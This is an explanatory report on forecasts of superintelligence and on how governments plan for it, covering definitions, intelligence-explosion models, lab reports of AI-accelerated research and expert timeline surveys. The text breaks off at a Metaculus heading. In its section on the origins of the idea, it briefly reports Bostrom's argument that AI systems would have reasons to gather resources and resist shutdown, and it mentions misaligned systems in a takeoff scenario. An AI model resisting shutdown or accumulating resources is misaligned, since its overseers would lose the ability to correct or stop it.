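# Superintelligent AI in Forecasts and Government Planning: Timelines, Risks and Economic Growth

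## What superintelligence is and how forecasts differ from plans

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but governments, companies and research institutes plan for it. They also plan for a much more modest outcome, in which AI, like earlier waves of computing, adds a little to productivity each year as firms slowly learn how to use it.

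In the key findings of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, the Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth. It also warns of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. In the report's mildest scenario, Slow Burn, AI progress slows and the economy barely gains. In its most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) pose severe risks. Take-Off also brings substantial economic growth, so planners cannot simply divide the scenarios into prosperous and dangerous ones.

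### Where the idea comes from

The central argument dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

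Much of the later dispute is about a premise Good did not defend, that once a machine can design a better machine, the improvements will continue and accelerate. Each improvement might be harder than the last, or might have to wait for experiments and chips that intelligence alone cannot speed up. Forecasters now model how these obstacles weigh against the gains from self-improvement. The other half of the modern debate is about control, which Good made a condition in his remark about docility but offered no method for securing.

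He also forecast that someone would, more likely than not, build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but this does not undermine his argument, which does not depend on when the first machine appears.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea under the name "technological singularity" in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so nobody should assume its intentions would be good, and that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. He also classified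 takeoffs, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, leaving governments time to legislate. A fast one would last minutes to days, so governments could use only what they had already prepared.

### Definitions, and how they move a date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions of advanced AI in current use. Language models drafted the study's text, and human researchers checked it. The table gives the definitions that matter most for reading forecasts, along with one for superintelligence.

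| Term | What has to be true | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI performs most cognitive tasks at or above human level | Its cost, and who has access to it |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone adopts them |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | How far it exceeds them |
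| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did | How general the system is |
| Superintelligence | AI clearly outperforms the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | How quickly it follows AGI |

Small differences in how AGI is defined can change when a forecaster expects it to arrive. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* restricts the definition to "most economically useful cognitive work". Current AI systems cannot reliably fold laundry. That does not matter under RAND Europe's definition, but a forecaster who counts physical work would not expect AGI until robots improve.

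Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about HLMI, which has two definitions. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues, in a larger and more recent survey, used the stricter wording in the table. A system that matched the typical worker in most professions but cost ten times the wage would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not Grace's.

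Another approach borrows from human psychology. Sarma and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks and co-authors split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted psychological test batteries to score AI systems on each. GPT-4 reached 27 percent of AGI and GPT-5, released in 2025, reached 57 percent. The overall figure hides a very uneven profile, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory, and does not show that the work is a little over half done.

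Unlike all of these, transformative AI is defined by its consequences. A narrow system that made scientific research ten times faster might qualify, while an AGI that its developer kept confined to a laboratory would not.

The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how much a forecast date can depend on the definition. In 2023 the median estimate gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047. For the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 should expect them to do every occupation at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions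 to think about feasibility, not adoption, which counts against this explanation. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, and a minister can't know that from a briefing that gives only one of the two dates.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

As of November 2026, the best AI systems are very strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker at tasks where a person has to judge the quality of the work. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model solved two open problems in black-hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes other Anthropic material in which the model solves most of an internal set of research tasks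 representing about a month of unpublished academic work, but shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as overestimating how novel a minor variation is. Outside testers have found similar limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also thinks it unlikely, but is not certain, that Anthropic's new model could fully automate AI research at the company.

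On this evidence, the systems fall well short of superintelligence, since they do not yet reliably match competent staff at ordinary office work. It is harder to tell whether they are close to AGI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real workplaces, because test designers favour tasks with clear right answers. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge part of this difficulty in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

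### Capability, deployment and social change

Even forecasters who share a definition may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- Capability: an AI system with the ability in question exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Deployment: companies build the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
- Social transformation: AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

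Outsiders may not know when a capability first exists. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for that study, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government waiting for public proof of a capability could still be waiting well after it exists.

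The later gaps can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Owners had to redesign buildings and production lines before the new motors raised productivity. AI may spread faster, because software reaches users over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but user numbers measure deployment, and that many people can try a chatbot while the organisation of work stays almost the same. The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the workflows that slow its adoption.

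A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right, because computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. A fifteen-year lag between the two would be short compared with the lag for electrification.

Distinguishing the stages does not resolve every disagreement. An economist might say 2045 because she expects slow adoption, or because she doubts that the capability will exist before 2040. Only in the second case do she and the researcher actually disagree, and asking both to date the same stage would show whether they do. Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information.

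The right stage to watch also depends on the decision. A system that can help someone design a weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has access to it, whether or not it appears in a popular product, and it may arrive before AGI. Security measures therefore have to respond to what systems can do, while labour and education policy can wait for changes in the job market. Some officials would prefer to watch the computing power used in training, because it is easier to observe than ability. Sarma and colleagues regard it as a crude guide, since the same amount of computing can produce systems of quite different ability, and developers can adjust their training to stay just under a threshold.

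### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, such as a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. With enough forecasts, anyone can check a forecaster's record by seeing, for example, whether about one in five of the events she rated at 20 percent happened.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future, with no probability attached. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely its five scenarios are and expects the real future to combine elements of them. It wrote all five as if the British government did nothing in response, so that officials could test policies against them. That assumption is sensible for a test, but it makes the scenarios unsuitable as forecasts, because a real government facing the Take-Off scenario would presumably respond.

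A plan sets out what to do, who does it and when. Good plans may draw on both forecasts and scenarios, but writers often switch between the three without telling the reader. RAND Europe writes that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but it gives no probability and calls the range one plausible scenario. It then recommends that the President of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report, because it considers near-term AGI "likely enough" to deserve serious attention. This is a claim about probability, but without a number, a sceptical official has no specific estimate to dispute.

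Sarma and colleagues defend using forecasts in roughly this way. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They plan for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way and stop arguing over exact dates. But budgets are finite, and a finance ministry deciding between flood defences and preparations for superintelligence needs at least a rough idea of how likely each danger is, which a scenario cannot provide.

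Even a good forecast does not settle what to do. An official may know that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening without knowing whether a given policy would lower that chance to 10 percent or leave it at 20. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outcome changes under different choices. A security official and a venture capitalist who agree on every probability could also reasonably disagree about whether to slow development down, because they care about different losses.

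Risk differs from deep uncertainty. An insurer with a century of river records faces risk, because it knows what a flood is and can estimate how often one comes. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the odds and may not even know all the possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science puts the future of AI in this category, and holds that more data and better calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty. That is too strong for parts of the subject. Testers can find out whether a model completes a month-long project, and Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in trends in computing power and investment. But nobody has a record of what happens after machines surpass human experts, because it has never happened. Few forecasts of AGI have come due, so there is little basis for saying who is good at making them, and people with similar training, in the same organisations,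 reach very different conclusions from the same data. A forecaster who puts the chance of superintelligence by some date at 10 percent, or at 60, is making a judgement without anything like the insurer's records to base it on.

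## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

Good's intelligence explosion would happen only if the AI research workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

### The loop and the equation behind it

AI developers improve their systems by using more computing power or by improving software, which here covers algorithms, training data and everything else apart from chips. More chips require more factories, which take years to build. Software has no such delay, so much of the recent work asks what would happen if software alone improved. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, coined their title's term for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The loop has four steps:

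1. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running experiments.
2. Their research produces better algorithms.
3. With better algorithms, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce finds the next improvement, and the loop starts again.

Eth and Davidson give a toy example of AI doing AI research. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks and progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows down if it takes more.

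Economists write the same idea as an equation:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A turns the right-hand side into A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, usually written as r = λ/β > 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

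The table works through two cases, both with β = 1 and a first doubling of four months.

| Doubling | Months needed if λ = 1.5 (r = 1.5) | Months needed if λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Third | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| All later doublings | 2.4 in total | No limit |

In the first case, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings fit within about 14 months. No real technology can do this, and the equation gives this result only because it puts no upper limit on A. In the second case, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so software takes 32 months to improve 32-fold, compared with 11 months in the first case.

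The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. A λ of 1.5 is generous, since it means doubling the workforce nearly triples the rate of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 0.6 for the effect of parallel work, then halves it to 0.3 because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. With a λ of 0.3 and the same r of 1.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the 14 months become five years.

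### What researchers estimate for r

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Nobody has yet seen AI do all of its own research, so estimates of r come from research done by people.

The best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The number of authors is a crude measure of effort, because the average author in a fast-growing field may be getting better or worse. Eth and Davidson's best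 guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

Five months later Davidson and Houlden started from the same 1.4 and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training run | 4.0 |
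| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
| Researchers lose the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware used to bring | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software matures | 1.2 |

The result is close to the initial estimate only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Without the correction for hardware scale, the same method gives about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden account for this sensitivity by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of only about 60 percent that progress would accelerate after full automation.

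### How large the speed-up might be

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. This multiplies research labour by 900 but speeds up software progress by much less, because the systems share the same chips and get in each other's way. Their simple formula gives a factor of 15. Estimates from interview surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28, but one survey had only five respondents. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy gains.

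Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, one year brought more AI progress than three years at the recent pace. In about 20 percent, it brought more than ten years' worth. For comparison, the advance from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT took three years. They think progress could not stay thirty times faster for a whole year without a new approach to AI.

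In the model's median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With an r of 1.2 and an exponent of 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits, and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. In the typical "explosion", progress therefore jumps to a much faster pace, speeds up a little more, and then slows.

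AI that speeds up research could overwhelm a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Eth and Davidson add that a software explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, would make computing power an even less reliable way for regulators to identify dangerous systems, because the most dangerous ones might need no more of it than earlier systems did.

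### What could slow or stop the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most disputed limit. Researchers test ideas by training systems, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden account for this, but their equation assumes that more researchers can always make up for some of the missing chips, so doubling the AI workforce always makes progress about 23 percent faster. If each researcher instead needs a certain amount of computing to be useful, the gain from adding researchers could shrink almost to nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which assumption is right, but their results were inconclusive.

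Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This helps only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on systems as large as the latest ones, each experiment may need as much computing power as before. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at large scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, many of the algorithms that AI researchers discover might be of little use until more chips arrive. But developers may have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips, and might look for different ones if the supply stopped.

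Some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has encountered it because its staff now have to review far more code than before. Eth and Davidson expect people to move to whatever work remains. Once AI does 95 percent of tasks, the last 5 percent could get twenty times as much human attention. The extra attention should help with code review, which many people can share, but probably less with deciding which line of research to pursue.

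Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's systems to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. In their model, AI brings a burst of progress and then leaves the harder problems to people. A METR test is consistent with this. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contestants had already made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, then made only small contributions. The models started from the heavily optimised version, so few easy improvements remained. The result is useful evidence about the harder stages of research, but it cannot show how much AI helps at the start of a new project.

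Training time could also limit the pace of progress. If each new system takes months to train, each round of improvement will take at least that long unless training runs get shorter. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and their main conclusions held.

Even without these obstacles, software progress would reach a limit, because a given set of chips can perform only so much computation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, by that limit, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times (six to sixteen orders of magnitude) as efficient as the first AI able to automate AI research. The first four orders of magnitude come from comparing the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs by adulthood with the 10^28 they assume it takes to train the first such AI. The rest is their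 guess at how much better than a brain a learning system could be. In a LessWrong comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two accepted that the range should be much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

Assuming a fixed supply of chips simplifies the mathematics, but developers would keep buying more. Davidson's earlier takeoff model, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), includes spending on chips and research into better ones. It also covers the period before full automation, when AI gradually takes over tasks and the tasks people still do limit overall progress. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later paper by Davidson,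 Hadshar and MacAskill, treats software as one of three feedback loops, alongside chip design and chip manufacturing. The hardware loops are slower, but they could sustain progress after software alone had reached its limits.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Companies and commentators often describe current developments as "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by the term. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, which has existed for years. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential progress, or for AI development without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean development without people, which the company does not claim to have reached.

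Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure quite different things:

- **Code:** Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are easy to count, but more of them need not mean better research.
- **Speed:** Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Surveys like this tend to overstate the benefit. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.
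- **Judgement:** When Anthropic compared its model's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50 percent, which is parity.
- **Computing:** OpenAI says that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.
- **Spending:** Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to a stronger model.

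The computing and spending figures show that researchers want to use AI, and a company is unlikely to spend so much on tools that do nothing, but the figures don't measure how much faster research became. Researchers may also misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year is more independent than the company's own figures, despite the redactions.

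### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether these gains are large enough to matter. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Forethought's models start on the day AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also covers the present, when AI does only part of it. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

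- **The return to research, which is equivalent to r.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and ask how much each extra point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for this.
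- **The effect of better algorithms on AI's ability.** A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.

Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The result is about 9 percent per point, less than the 15 percent needed.

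The loop may be closer to sustaining itself than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year when all parts of development are counted. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate, so the loop would already sustain itself. Other changes would put it further away. A twofold speed-up, the top of METR's survey range, gives only about 4 percent a point. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, given how much computing OpenAI has moved to AI coding. If algorithms have not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1. The 9 percent figure also combines staff reports about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model.

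An average over 16 points also does not show whether the gain per point rose. It probably did, because early chatbots contributed little to AI research. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, each of them would have met the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose", which seems right.

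*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 the effect dies away. A developer could pass 1 well before anyone saw progress speed up, just as an epidemic can begin with only a few cases. Progress can also be very fast with a number below 1, for example because a company is rapidly buying more chips. A doubling in a company's pace is therefore not enough to tell whether its number is above or below 1.

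Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms. Those skills are enough to keep the loop going, but the broader abilities that most of the economy needs might improve no faster than before. A government could then see a rapid series of mathematical breakthroughs with almost no change in productivity. The narrow systems might also discover something that lets the broader abilities catch up, such as a way for AI to keep learning on the job from a few examples. There is also an economic loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips, and some economists argue that this could lead to explosive growth.

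Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners who expect long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Only AI companies can measure this well, and they have commercial reasons to keep the figures private. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI labour. They found no public data on spending on AI labour.

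## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say about dates

AI companies keep most of their measurements private, so outsiders who want a date for AGI usually have to rely on people's forecasts. The research project AI Impacts asks thousands of AI researchers the same questions every year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, and the website Metaculus lets anyone post a forecast and revise it at any time. Their latest central estimates range from 2028 to 2098, partly because they ask about different events.

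### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team writes to every researcher it can reach who has published in one of six leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. It pays those who answer and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates leave out any delay from a large war or a collapse in research funding.

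Each respondent gives several points on a curve, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The team fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 50 and 5 percent. Their average is 50 percent, the same as if all three had said 50, so the date alone cannot show whether researchers agree. AI Impacts reported large differences between individuals in 2023. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed that year's answers and, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, released code that anyone can use to try other methods.

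The HLMI dates below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
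| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The survey team later gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2060, so many accounts describe the shift in the next survey as 13 years. The 2016 survey's date for full automation comes from the median answer, a century, rather than from an averaged curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists that answer in its appendix.

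The largest change came between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey taken fourteen months after the previous one, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The new survey also drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change could come from asking different people. AI Impacts found that the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk, but this doesn't show whether it gave similar dates.

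AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Cunningham and colleagues use that model as the starting point for their estimate of how much AI has sped up AI research.

Researchers have tended to expect a long gap between HLMI and superintelligence. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports similar expectations from a survey run in 2012 and 2013, in which experts thought superintelligence would follow in less than 30 years. These takeoffs are much slower than those Davidson and Houlden modelled. Yet the median respondent in 2022 also thought there was about an even chance that the argument for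 an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The two answers are compatible, because someone can think a fast takeoff is as likely as not and still think that superintelligence could take decades otherwise.

### Why full automation comes out so much later

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour appears in every survey. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of researcher. It was still 56 years in 2024, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why it is so large.

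One likely cause is that respondents in the full-automation group first estimate when machines could take over several specific occupations, including their own, AI researcher. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have just been thinking about the hardest case when they give a date for all occupations. The HLMI group goes straight to the general question.

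Small changes of opinion also move distant dates more than near ones. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI rose from 10 percent by 2027 to 50 percent by 2047, or about two percentage points a year. For full automation, it rose from 10 percent by 2037 to 50 percent by 2116, or about half a point a year. If every respondent raised their probabilities by five points, the HLMI date would move roughly two and a half years earlier and the full-automation date ten years earlier. This helps explain how the full-automation date could move 48 years earlier between two surveys fourteen months apart.

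Forecasts of the same event vary with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches a given level, and others for the chance that HLMI arrives by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, but people asked for a chance tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts dates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023. Framing probably did not cause that movement, since AI Impacts used both versions, with almost identical wording, in both years. The movement towards earlier dates is therefore better evidence than any single date.

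### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its panel to follow the same people over several years, so a change in their forecast dates means that they have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from computer scientists, AI company staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and members of the public. Many of the questions are about the next few years, so the institute can check those answers while the panel is still running.

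The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Panellists forecast whether, and when, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

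That assumption makes the dates sound earlier than they are. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, which is 40 percent. Her date for a 50 percent chance would be some years later. A briefing that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" also leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not arrive this century.

The panel gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, although its target should be easier to reach. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, while the panel's standard covers only non-physical occupations. The AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI by 2042. The panel answered sixteen months later, after a great deal of progress, and said 2050. One possible reason is that the panel includes economists and policy specialists, who may be more sceptical than AI researchers. Another is that its members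 had to predict when most of them would agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years after the first capable system. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the gap.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty, so much doubt would remain even if the experts agreed with each other. The vast majority of their forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Portfolio reports that the public forecast slower progress than the experts on 71 percent of questions. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent.

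Experts' forecasts of AI progress have so far been too slow. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July 2025.

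This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though it is unclear by how much. Benchmarks mostly cover work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. A panellist could badly misjudge mathematics scores and still be right that AI will take decades to match a good lawyer or hospital manager at everything they do.

### Metaculus

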